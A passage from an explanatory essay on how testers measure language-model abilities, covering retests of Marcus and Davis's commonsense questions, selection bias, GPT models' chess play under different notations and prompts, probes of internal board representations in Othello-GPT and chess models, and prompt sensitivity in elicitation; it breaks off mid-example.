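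Even the full list was not a fair sample. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well, keeping no record of them. They disclosed this and called their own totals "essentially meaningless".

A little arithmetic shows how much selection can do. Suppose a model gets 80% of some kind of question right, and a critic tries ten of them. If the answers are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The critic therefore finds at least one failure with probability

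1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Suppose an enthusiast tries ten questions on a much worse model, which gets only 20% right. The chance that all ten answers are wrong is again 0.8¹⁰, so the enthusiast has the same 89% chance of finding at least one success. Someone who sees only the published example can't tell the good model from the bad one. Asking more questions makes this worse, because a model that got 92% of eighty questions right would still get about six wrong, enough to fill the article.

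Enthusiasts, like critics, selected which answers to report. Marcus pointed out in The Gradient that *The Economist* discarded four weaker answers for every one it published in its interview with GPT-2. If GPT-2 gave a good answer only one time in five, an editor choosing from five answers would still have at least one good one 67% of the time. Among the critics, Davis described a later set of his own results, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He had left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 correctly answered a question about two children and a cat.

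Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that brief interactions with a language model are often misleading. He did not consider one failure reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, or one success strong evidence of a general ability. His example of such a success, which he described as potentially cherry-picked, was the unicorn that GPT-4 drew for Bubeck's group.

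### Asking newer versions of GPT-3

People began retesting Marcus's questions soon after GPT-3 appeared. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* used a prompt that described a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly, and then asked GPT-3 versions of the questions Marcus had put to GPT-2. GPT-3 handled all of them well.

Alexander published the best-known retest on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022. He tested an improved version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and on the six published failures of the original GPT-3.

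| Prompt, in short | Older model | Improved GPT-3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One cookie on each of four plates: how many? | 24 (GPT-2) | 4 |
| Someone grew up in Hamburg and speaks fluent … | English (GPT-2) | German |
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | The drinker dies (GPT-3) | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3) | Take the legs off the table |

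By his count, the improved model got between five and seven of the nine right, and four and a half of the six. The range for the nine reflects doubts about what the right answer was. The model completed a sentence about someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, by having her speak fluent Spanish and call herself a proud Latina. Marcus had wanted the answer to be English. Alexander replied that Americans speaking English don't tell each other they are fluent in it, so a person who mentions being fluent probably means another language.

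Marcus and Davis's stronger objection was that Alexander had retested only questions that the older models got wrong, so his method could detect improvement but not deterioration. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022), they reran the whole list, about eighty prompts after removing repeats. The improved GPT-3 succeeded on 50%, up from 45% in 2020, but it did worse in places. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly counted seven frogs on the log, where GPT-2 had said seventeen, but the 2022 version said five.

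Their objection can be taken further. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, and someone collects the questions it failed and asks it them again, it will get about half of them right without having improved. Something like this may have happened to Alexander. Two of his four clear successes on the GPT-3 questions, the dining table and the glass of lemonade stirred with a cigarette, were the two that the original GPT-3 had already answered acceptably at the other setting.

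But the rerun by Davis and Marcus doesn't show that progress had stalled. With so few questions, chance could easily produce a gap of five points or hide a real improvement of ten. They also marked strictly, and failed one answer about eating soup without a spoon only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. They noted that the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly stayed on topic, an improvement that barely shows in a count of passes and failures.

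The randomness in GPT-3's answers misled at least one other tester. The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes how Gary Smith, an economist and critic of AI, asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes and got four conflicting answers. When he tried again in March 2022, he got the same sensible answer twice, and he suspected that OpenAI's contractors were writing in better answers by hand. OpenAI denied that it hired people to edit answers, and Smith said he had been mistaken. A reader of the post asked GPT-3 another of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, several times in a row. GPT-3 sometimes chose the match and once said either would do, so some of the overnight corrections Smith had noticed could have been chance.

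### GPT-4 and the fifteen questions

In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, a member of an online forum told it to complete prompts in fifty words or less, then gave it all fifteen of Alexander's. GPT-4 answered every one correctly. Nine of the fifteen were GPT-2's failures, and the improved GPT-3 had already solved about ten of the total. GPT-4 was the first of these models to solve the rest, including the prompt about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. The result is sometimes wrongly described as GPT-4 solving fifteen problems that had defeated GPT-3.

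Other members of the forum objected that the questions were famous by then and had almost certainly entered the training data, so the tester should have reworded them. One commenter had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another argued that copying from the internet would hardly have helped, because the published articles quoted the models' wrong answers. But for some of the failures in their article, Marcus and Davis had also explained what a sensible answer would be, such as tipping the table on its side or taking its legs off, so a model trained on the article would have seen those solutions too.

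A couple of reworded examples are weak evidence against memorisation. Researchers later systematically altered hundreds of puzzles at a time. Memorisation is also a less plausible explanation for these fifteen questions than for an exam, because the improved GPT-3 had already passed most of them and Alexander had paired each with a similar question of his own.

### Letters, words and tokens

The same forum discussion included a question that GPT-4 got wrong: "What is the third letter of the third word of this sentence." GPT-4 replied that the third word was "third" and that its third letter was "i". The third word is "the", so the correct answer was "e". Marcus had complained on Twitter about failures of this sort. He granted that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, but could not imagine how anyone would make a system safe and ethical if it didn't understand the word "third".

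The usual explanation for language models' mistakes about letters is that the models never receive letters. Software replaces each token of the text with a number, its place in the model's vocabulary. A common word such as "third" is usually a single token, so the model gets one number, which doesn't show that the word has five letters or that the third is an "i". The model can learn this only from text that happens to discuss spelling. Someone who learned a language entirely by ear would have similar trouble with its spelling, however well they spoke it.

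Tokens don't explain this mistake, however. GPT-4 was right that the third letter of "third" is "i", but it had picked the wrong word, and tokens preserve the boundaries between words. In the same conversation, it correctly named the third word of one sentence before the mistake and the second word of another after it. One commenter guessed that GPT-4 had seen few examples in training, because people rarely refer to words by their position in a sentence. GPT-4 may also have made the mistake because the question required it to combine two steps. Another commenter admitted to missing the error when reading the exchange.

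A model can avoid mistakes about letters by spelling the word out first, because each letter then becomes a separate token it can count. Reasoning models have room to do this before they answer. OpenAI's o1, the first of them, could count the r's in "strawberry", which earlier chat models had notoriously got wrong. Such mistakes mattered for tasks like crosswords, but they had more to do with how a model receives text than with whether it can reason about what the text describes.

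### These questions, or this kind of question?

Retests within about three years refuted the prediction that the published questions would stay hard for language models. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, Marcus defended a different prediction, that whole classes of question would stay hard even as models came to answer individual examples correctly. He agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no reason to think that they had gained an understanding of the world. He listed the areas in which they were still weak: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of people and objects, and staying on the subject.

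Marcus offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he also expected them to. The bet could not have settled much, because two people might try 500 questions in a day, and a model that got 98% of them right would still get ten wrong.

To test the prediction about classes, someone would have to define each class in advance and write many new questions without first checking which ones a model fails. They would keep the questions private, give them to ordinary people for comparison, and give each new model a fresh batch. If Marcus is right, each new generation of models should still score well below the people. The difficulty would also have to stay fixed. Marcus allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take "three paragraphs in a prompt rather than one". People also lose track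 of long enough puzzles, and if testers can keep lengthening a question until the model fails, the prediction can never turn out false.

Alexander put Marcus's questions to a single five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He also gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. As an example, he suggested that it might beat a ten-year-old on questions like these. This forecast is a better statement of the disagreement than the bet, because it has a date and a human standard.

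At least one kind of common-sense question had already stopped being hard for language models. In a Winograd schema, the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't give the answer, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Davis had helped devise the test. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, reported that BERT, a language model from 2018, did slightly worse than chance on one set of these questions, while a newer model, DeBERTa, got 96%. Davis tested GPT-3 on some Winograd schemas in 2022 but left them out of his published results because he had been confident that it would do well.

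High scores on Winograd schemas don't prove that a model has common sense, since it may exploit accidental patterns in the wording. The same doubt would apply to a high score on any of Marcus's classes, so he would need to say beforehand what score on what sort of test would change his mind. Optimists, for their part, couldn't assume that every weakness would disappear on schedule. In 2023 Bowman thought that language models still had systematic trouble with some things as simple as negation, and saw "few grounds to predict" whether or when that would change.

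### Moving the goalposts

Alexander complained that whenever a bigger model did the tasks on the latest list, the critics found slightly harder ones. Many of Marcus's opponents called this moving the goalposts. Marcus replied that his standards had not changed since he and Davis set them out in *Rebooting AI*, which went to press in 2019, before they had heard of GPT-2.

Someone in the forum discussion of GPT-4 gave a different defence, which doesn't depend on what Marcus wrote in 2019. There is no agreed test of general intelligence and no complete list of the abilities it requires, so when someone claims that a model has it, a critic can only look for important human abilities that the model lacks. If the next model gains those abilities but lacks others, the critic can fairly say that it isn't generally intelligent yet.

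Alexander had conceded a similar point. He imagined improving ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords and could not tell whether a conversation had just begun. A programmer could fix that flaw and the next one critics found, and ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. He therefore said his retest did not prove Marcus wrong.

New counterexamples are a fair reply to the claim that a model is already an AGI, but a much weaker defence of the claim that language models need a different design. Marcus had used the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence for the second claim. When a larger model of much the same design succeeded, he should have counted that as evidence against the claim, not just replaced the old examples with new ones.

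### Failures that go out of date

A report of a failure can also mislead readers long after it stops being accurate. Bowman called describing the best systems as less capable than they are "underclaiming". One of his examples was the experiment by Jia and Liang that Marcus had cited in 2018, in which adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage led systems to answer questions about it wrongly. Researchers were still citing it years later as a fact about current models, though Bowman pointed out that by 2019 newer models had cut the error rate on the altered passages by about half. He also picked ten papers at random from those analysing language models at a 2021 conference, and none of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019.

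Bowman was particularly wary of test questions that people had collected because some model got them wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, a patient tester can assemble a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that test, whatever their general ability. This applies to a list filtered through AI Dungeon, which is another reason to put little weight on GPT-3's scores of 45% and 50%.

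He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the tester set out to trick it. In August 2020 Marcus and Davis named their model, GPT-3, which was then about the best available. They disclosed that they had looked for hard questions and filtered out easy ones, but only in the online record, which most readers of the magazine would not have seen.

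Bowman did not ask for the same from people who report successes, because developers try to preserve successes from one model to the next and fix failures. The frogs on the log are an exception, since GPT-3 once answered that question correctly and later got it wrong. But old successes are usually a better guide than old failures to what current models can do.

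## Chess in 2023: how notation and prompt changed what the models could do

By October 2023, several testers had found that the same model could play a legal game of chess or a hopeless one depending on how they wrote down the moves. They had also found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model OpenAI released in September, played much better than GPT-4. Marcus and Davis wrote that October that models could not reliably follow the rules of chess, and videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves seemed to support them.

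### One position written three ways

Players usually record a chess game in PGN (Portable Game Notation), which lists the moves from the start. Here are the first four moves by each side in a common opening, the Ruy Lopez:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6 dxc6
```

The letter and number at the end of each move give the column and row of the square the piece moves to. A capital letter at the beginning names the piece (N for knight, B for bishop), pawn moves have no capital, and x marks a capture.

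FEN (Forsyth-Edwards Notation) describes a single position in one line. This is the position after those moves:

```
r1bqkbnr/1pp2ppp/p1p5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 0 5
```

The first part goes through the board row by row from the top, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. After that, "w" means that it is White's turn, and "KQkq" that both players may still castle (a joint move of king and rook) on either side. The rest covers a special pawn capture and the move count. A drawn board shows the same position, with dots for empty squares:

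```
8  r . b q k b n r
7  . p p . . p p p
6  p . p . . . . .
5  . . . . p . . .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R N B Q K . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

PGN lists moves without showing where the pieces stand. The move 4. Bxc6 records only that a bishop captured something on c6, and the reader has to remember that Black's knight had gone there on the second move. Black's reply, dxc6, captures the bishop without naming it. A model that reads PGN therefore has to work out the board from the moves, as a blindfold player does, and this gets harder as the game gets longer. One shortcut is to assume that a piece is still where it last moved, but this becomes less reliable as pieces move repeatedly and are captured.

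FEN gives the current position, so the reader doesn't have to remember earlier moves. A model still has to convert "1pp2ppp" into squares, and it was probably trained on less FEN than PGN, since people publish huge numbers of games as PGN. A drawn board is clearest for a person, who can see which pieces are next to each other. A language model receives the drawing as a single sequence of tokens, in which vertically adjacent squares are a whole row apart. The drawing also omits whose turn it is and who may castle.

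### ChatGPT with and without the full record

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, compares two ways of playing chess against ChatGPT. In the usual way, the user and ChatGPT exchange one move at a time over the conversation. In the other, the user opens with a special prompt, which the poster found in an online comment, and then sends ChatGPT the whole record of the game at every turn. ChatGPT played some of the games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength.

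| Opponent | How the tester sent the moves | What ChatGPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|
| The tester, playing a bizarre opening | Full record | Gave checkmate on move 19 |
| Stockfish level 1 | Full record | Gave checkmate on move 22 |
| Stockfish level 2 | Full record | Was winning easily, then tried to capture its own queen on move 33 |
| Stockfish level 3 | Full record | Tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20 |
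| The tester, playing an unusual opening | Ordinary conversation | Could not produce a legal move by move 8 |
| Stockfish level 1 | Ordinary conversation | Could not produce a legal move by move 14 |

With the full record, ChatGPT-3.5 usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves, at a strength the tester put at about 1000 Elo. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, calculated from results against rated opponents. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score is

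1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Two equal players each expect 50%, and a player rated 400 points above the opponent expects about 91%. Ratings rise when a player does better than the formula predicts and fall when they do worse. Because they depend on the opponents' ratings, an error in those carries over. The tester took Stockfish's levels to be worth about 850, 950 and 1050, and warned that different sources gave different figures.

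Six games are too few to measure strength, but they give more evidence about legality, because every move tests it. In the four games with the full record, ChatGPT-3.5 made about ninety legal moves before its two failures. A model that only guessed plausible moves from memory would be unlikely to have lasted so long in the game with the bizarre opening, where the final checkmate depended on at least six of its pieces. The two games in ordinary conversation contained only about twenty legal moves. Two failures under each condition are too few to establish how large the gap was. The tester also changed two things at once, the opening instructions and the repetition of the record.

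The tester thought a complete record helped because it looks more like the games in the model's training data, where conversation seldom interrupts the moves. GPT-4 depended much less on having a complete record. It played legally for a long time in ordinary conversation and checkmated the tester in 24 moves, but did not recognise the checkmate, even when the tester asked what to play next. The tester published all the ChatGPT-3.5 games but only some of GPT-4's.

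Readers of the post suggested giving the model FEN so that it would not have to reconstruct the board. In a test posted in the comments, GPT-3.5 did worse with FEN, making its first illegal move on move 7 and many more from about move 13. But the model had to update the FEN itself and got it wrong from the start, so each new move began from a faulty description. The test therefore shows that GPT-3.5 was bad at writing FEN, but not whether it could use a correct one. FEN can work for language models. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a model on chess positions in FEN and measured its strength at 1788 Elo against Stockfish.

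Another user had GPT-3.5 play 19 games against people on Chess.com, again sending the full list of moves each time. The prompt told the model that it was a chess grandmaster and should return only its next move. The model won 11 games, lost 6 and drew 2, and finished with a rating of 1402. The user counted any illegal move as a resignation, which is stricter than the LessWrong tester's rule of asking again. The model still completed a legal game of 61 moves.

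The 400 points between the two estimates may mean little. Chess.com rates its own players against each other using a related method called Glicko, so its ratings aren't directly comparable with Stockfish's. The sample was also small. The model scored 12 points from 19 games, or 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 84%. By the formula above, that puts the model anywhere from 50 points below its opponents' average to 280 above it. In two further games, the same user found that GPT-4 made numerous illegal moves, which contradicts the LessWrong tester's experience and is a reason to doubt both accounts of GPT-4.

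### Slatton changes his mind

The best-known reversal came from Grant Slatton, who had been trying to build a chess bot on GPT-4 and expected it to reach about 1000 Elo (Slatton, 2023). He gave it long prompts and descriptions of the board and had it write out a chain of thought, but it lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead. He posted that GPT-4 "cannot play chess".

On 18 September 2023 he posted that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of about 1800. This time he sent the model only a PGN record made to look like a game between grandmasters. It beat Stockfish at level 4 on the website Lichess, lost respectably at level 5, and never attempted an illegal move. Someone else then ran 150 games between the model and Stockfish and 30 between it and GPT-4. They also estimated its rating at about 1800, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal, leaving about 24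 illegal ones.

The figure of 1800 is less certain than it looks. Slatton rated Stockfish's level 4 at 1700, while the LessWrong tester had rated level 3 on the same website at 1050, and one level is unlikely to add 650 points. But few doubted that the new model was far better than the chat models, since casual players who tried it lost.

Slatton had changed both the model and the prompt, so his two results could not show which change had made the difference. He blamed the extra training that turns a completion model into a chat model. He also now believed a claim by Boris Power, an OpenAI employee, that GPT-4 played at about 1800, which he took to apply to GPT-4 before its chat training, a version the public could not use. Someone replying in the same thread blamed the prompts and advised him to drop the explanations and stay close to a pure list of moves.

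One post immediately presented the result to Marcus and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a refutation of the claim that language models can't reason and don't form world models. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher rejected that conclusion but found the result intriguing enough to try to reproduce it with many more games.

The comparison between the two models is more useful for the AGI dispute than either rating. GPT-4 was better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at nearly everything else people tested, but much worse at chess. Anyone who treats illegal chess moves as a measure of distance from general intelligence would have to conclude that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was closer to it than GPT-4, and so would an optimist who counts 1800 Elo as progress towards AGI.

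### Predicting a game and winning it

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess so that anyone could play it, and described the results four days after Slatton's post. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, began each game record with a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The idea is that a model trained to continue text should continue a game between champions with strong moves. Carlini thought the ratings made little difference, but he had not tested this carefully. He saw no illegal moves among the several thousand the model played.

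A missing space in the prompt caused one apparent failure. PGN writes kingside castling as O-O and queenside castling as O-O-O. When one of Carlini's colleagues castled kingside, the record ended in "O-O", and the model added "-O", turning its opponent's move into queenside castling instead of making its own move. Carlini had left out final spaces because the model's tokens usually include the space before a word, which makes text ending in a space unusual input. He fixed the problem by adding a space after "O-O" in this one case. A tester who looked only at the output would have recorded an illegal move and might have blamed the model's grasp of chess.

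Carlini also showed that the model wasn't playing to win. In a joke opening called the Bongcloud, White moves the king out on the second move. The model replied by moving its own king out, which is an equally terrible move. Carlini guessed that people who play the Bongcloud are seldom serious, so in recorded games their opponents often copy it, as happened in a well-known game between grandmasters Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. A member of LessWrong then moved White's king five times in a row, out to the edge of the board. The model copied each move with its own king and was checkmated on move nine.

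To measure the model's strength more systematically, Carlini used Lichess puzzles, which require the solver to find every move of a winning sequence. The puzzles come as FEN, which the model handled poorly, so he traced several thousand of them back to their original games and gave the model the full PGN. It solved one puzzle that Lichess rates at 2600 but missed another that only required a pawn push.

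He then used a program to find a different sequence of legal moves leading to the same position. These sequences included many absurd moves, such as giving away a queen for nothing. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after the implausible moves as after the real ones. An ordinary chess program would have chosen the same move in both cases, because only the position matters for choosing a move.

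Carlini offered two explanations. The model may have taken the silly moves as a sign that the players were weak and predicted weak moves to match, or the unusual moves may have made it lose track of the board. Under the first explanation, the model could still have found the right move from that record but predicted a weaker one, whereas under the second it couldn't have found it. The puzzle scores alone can't show which explanation is correct, because either would produce the same drop.

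### Why chat models played worse

Slatton's guess about chat training got a broader test in November 2024, when the blogger Dynomight played a range of language models against Stockfish on its easiest setting. Dataconomy (2024) reported that a small model, llama-3.2-3b, lost all fifty of its games and that much larger models did only slightly better. The exception was again gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was by then over a year old.

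Dynomight then experimented with prompts, and Willison (2024) summarised the results in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. Two changes helped most with GPT-4o, a chat model. One was to put three examples in the prompt, each pairing a list of moves with a good reply. The other was to have the model repeat the entire game before giving its next move. Repeating the game puts an unbroken record directly before the new move, so the chat model is again continuing a PGN file. With prompts like these, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The model evidently already had the skill, but the chat format made it hard to use.

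The chat format can't be the whole explanation, because models from other companies played chess poorly in any format. Willison pointed to a paper in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data had included chess games in PGN, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. That would explain why OpenAI's models could play and why PGN suited them. It may also explain why their moves tended to be good, since models imitate their training data and this data would have included few beginners' games.

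*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) separates the wording of a prompt from its format more carefully. The researchers stopped nearly 7,000 games at random points and asked for the next move. Among prompts that nearly always produced something in chess notation, the chat version of GPT-3.5 made illegal moves about 5% of the time with the best prompt and just over 25% with the worst. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. Performance fell sharply when the researchers added sample answers to the prompt, whereas Dynomight's examples had helped. The samples showed moves without positions, and one of them, "aRxd3#", isn't correct notation.

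The researchers next fine-tuned the chat model, training it further on good moves, once for each prompt. This removed most of the difference between wordings, but the model still made more illegal moves when a game was split into alternating messages than when it was given in a single block. A reader objected that more training might have closed that gap too. None of the fine-tuned chat models became as dependable as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though the best prompts led to moves of similar quality in positions where every version played legally.

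The split into messages would be a minor nuisance to a person who knows chess. GPT-3.5 could not get past it, even with practice. This is a real limitation, and it supports Marcus's complaint that the models transfer poorly to unfamiliar conditions. But it is a limitation in using a skill, and the videos of illegal moves had led people to think the models had no such skill.

### Looking for a board inside the network

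The LessWrong tester thought a single legal game after a bizarre opening proved that ChatGPT had an internal picture of the board. Others suspected it relied on simple rules, such as looking up where each piece last moved. Either mechanism could produce long runs of legal moves, so researchers looked inside networks small enough to study.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves in Othello. Players of the game place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. A disc can change colour many times without any move naming its square, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each disc. The researchers gave the model no information about the board or the rules, and represented each square simply as a token.

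On games it had not seen, Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening squares and retrained the model without the games that began there, a quarter of the total. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. Here the probes predicted whether a given square was empty, black or white. If a probe succeeds on games it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. But a probe could also compute part of the answer itself, so they ran the same probes on a network with random settings. The probes got about 26% of squares wrong on that network, while the best probe on the trained network got 1.7%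 wrong.

A network can contain information without using it. To check, the researchers altered the activations partway through the calculation so that the probe would classify one disc as the other colour. If Othello-GPT used this internal board to predict moves, its predictions should change to the moves that were legal on the altered board, and they did. Measured against those moves, its predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

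The successful probes were small neural networks, while simpler ones, called linear probes, failed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked if they labeled pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello work with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

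Chess is a harder case because its pieces move in different ways and people's games are not random. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. The model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen rated at about 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, each had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

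A linear probe identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. When Karvonen first described the project in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, readers discussed a figure of 99.2% and pointed out that it was per square. A board has 64 squares. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 0.60

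so about two boards in five would contain a mistake. At 99.6%, about 77% of boards would be entirely correct. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a misplaced piece makes two squares wrong at once, the one it left and the one it reached. If mistakes cluster like this, more boards are perfect than the formula suggests. A mistake by the probe is also not always a mistake by the model, since a linear probe may misread information that the network uses correctly.

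Karvonen also tested whether the model used its internal board. He picked a piece the model was about to move and erased it from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the erasure, only 41% of the model's moves would have been legal on a board lacking that piece, mostly because the model still moved the piece. The erasure raised the share of legal moves to 92%.

The same model provides evidence on Carlini's puzzle results. Its activations also contained an estimate of how strong the players were. After twenty random opening moves, its score against Stockfish fell from 70% to 17%, and a probe classified 99.4% of such games as between weak players. Karvonen then pushed the activations in the direction corresponding to strong players, and the score rose to 43%. The model had therefore been playing below its ability, which fits Carlini's first explanation. The score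 did not fully recover, so confusion about the board may have contributed too. Karvonen's small model may also differ from OpenAI's.

There is also evidence that the internal board is incomplete. PGN marks a move that gives check with a plus sign. Prince, a blogger who worked on the smaller version of Karvonen's model, reported that removing the sign gave the model nearly a 40% chance of making an illegal move. A player who sees the board doesn't need the sign, but the model had learned to rely on it because every check in its training data had one.

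### Marcus on chess and world models in 2025

In June 2025 Marcus made chess the main example in a general argument about language models, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He said a world model must be persistent, stable and updatable. Ordinary chess programs have had such a model since Alan Turing designed his program on paper in the 1940s. They record which piece is on which square and update the record after every move. Marcus argued that language models get through the opening by imitating common sequences, then get lost in the middle of the game, where there are too many positions to memorise. He concluded that they make illegal moves because they never form a proper model of the board.

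His best evidence is that ChatGPT could explain a rule it didn't follow in play. When he asked whether a queen can jump over a knight, it answered correctly that she can't and explained why, but in a game that a reader sent him, it tried to make that move. A person who could explain the rule so clearly would apply it, so ChatGPT's knowledge of the rules as text was not controlling its play. He also cited a game in which Acher found o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, moving a pawn that was shielding its king from attack.

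The evidence from 2023 and 2024 is harder to reconcile with the argument. If language models could only imitate openings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct should have failed in the middle game, but it solved puzzles from that stage and one of its games lasted 147 moves. Marcus accepted that the Othello work was solid, then wrote that as far as he knew nobody had derived a world model from a network anywhere else, "not in more complicated games". Karvonen had published his chess results more than a year earlier. Marcus could rightly reply that Karvonen's model reveals little about ChatGPT because it was small and had learned only chess, but Othello-GPT has the same limitations.

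Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a world model. Marcus wants something like a database, in which a programmer can point to an entry. A linear probe comes close, because a researcher can use it to find where the network represents a pawn on a given square and erase that pawn. But the board in these networks is less persistent than Marcus requires. Carlini observed that the model has to go through the whole game again to produce each move. Only the text lasts from one turn to the next, and the network computes the position from it.

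Strong chess players sometimes attempt illegal moves when they play blindfold, because their picture of the board has gone wrong in one place. A language model's illegal moves could have the same cause, so they don't show that it has no picture of the board. The problem would then be poor accuracy, which more or better training might fix. The illegal moves support the claim in Marcus's title, which is about "robust" world models, but they fall well short of showing that language models never form proper world models of anything, as he went on to claim.

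Marcus was right that the problem had outlasted 2023. He reported in August 2025 that it persisted in GPT-5, and *ChessBench* (2026), a short paper written by Claude, reports that only 8% of a Claude Opus model's moves were legal, rising to 73% when the prompt listed the legal moves. These were general models, trained on chess among many other subjects. Karvonen's network was thousands of times smaller than GPT-3 and had no built-in board or statement of the rules, yet it learned from game records alone to play legally 99.8% of the time. A network can therefore learn to track a chessboard without explicit symbols, though a conventional program with the board stored in memory makes no illegal moves.

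## Prompts, room to reason and tools: how testers draw out an ability

GPT-4o played chess much better when told to repeat the whole game before each move. Prompting and other kinds of elicitation can matter just as much in arithmetic and puzzles. In 2025, people argued publicly about elicitation after Apple researchers reported that reasoning models failed completely on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles.

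### What a test score measures

A test score belongs to a model used in a particular way. Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs the prompt, including any examples in it, and the sampling rule, which governs how the program picks tokens and how many answers it draws. They also need to know how long the output could be and which tools the model could use. Call all of this the set-up, e, and let S(e) be the model's average score on a task with that set-up. The model's capability at the task is its best score over a stated set of set-ups, E, within a stated budget, B:

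C = max S(e), over every e in E that costs no more than B

The budget can be money, tokens or hours of the tester's time. Testers have to state it, because a developer could teach a network almost any task with unlimited training.

Capability here means a model's best score across a set of set-ups, so its score under any one of them is only a lower bound. GPT-4 scored 0% on five-digit multiplication when asked a plain question, a bound that ruled nothing out. Worked examples and a chain of thought raised the bound to 44%. To show that a model can't do something, a tester needs a reason to think that no other set-up in the set would work. A single failure seldom provides that reason, so the tester needs to see the model fail under many different set-ups.

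Searching for the best set-up can also exaggerate a model's ability. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 new questions each. By chance alone, the best prompt will score about 63% on average. The tester can correct for this by retesting that prompt on fresh questions.

### Rewording and worked examples

Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of formatting in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They varied details such as spacing, capitals and punctuation while keeping the prompt's content the same. With one version of Meta's Llama 2, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity remained in larger models and when prompts included more examples.

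Wording still affected scores in 2025. Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran part of the Apple study and noticed that Claude models seemed to do much better on a river-crossing puzzle when it was about "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals" than when it was about actors and their agents. Sometimes a model gave the right answer although its chain of thought had failed to find one, which Chan took as a sign that the familiar names had triggered a memorised solution. A better score after rewording can therefore come from memory, and the tester has to rule that out before crediting the model with the skill.

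Examples that give only the answers do little to help language models multiply. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) put an explanation of long multiplication in the prompt, followed by examples such as 22 times 2 with the answer 44. GPT-4 and the other models they tested did hardly any better than on plain questions. The examples showed the form of an answer, which the models could already produce, but not the steps for reaching it.

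### A multiplication, digit by digit

GPT-4 got 10,231 × 48,199 wrong when it answered at once. On paper, a person would multiply 48,199 by each digit of the other number, shift each result to its proper place and add them up:

```
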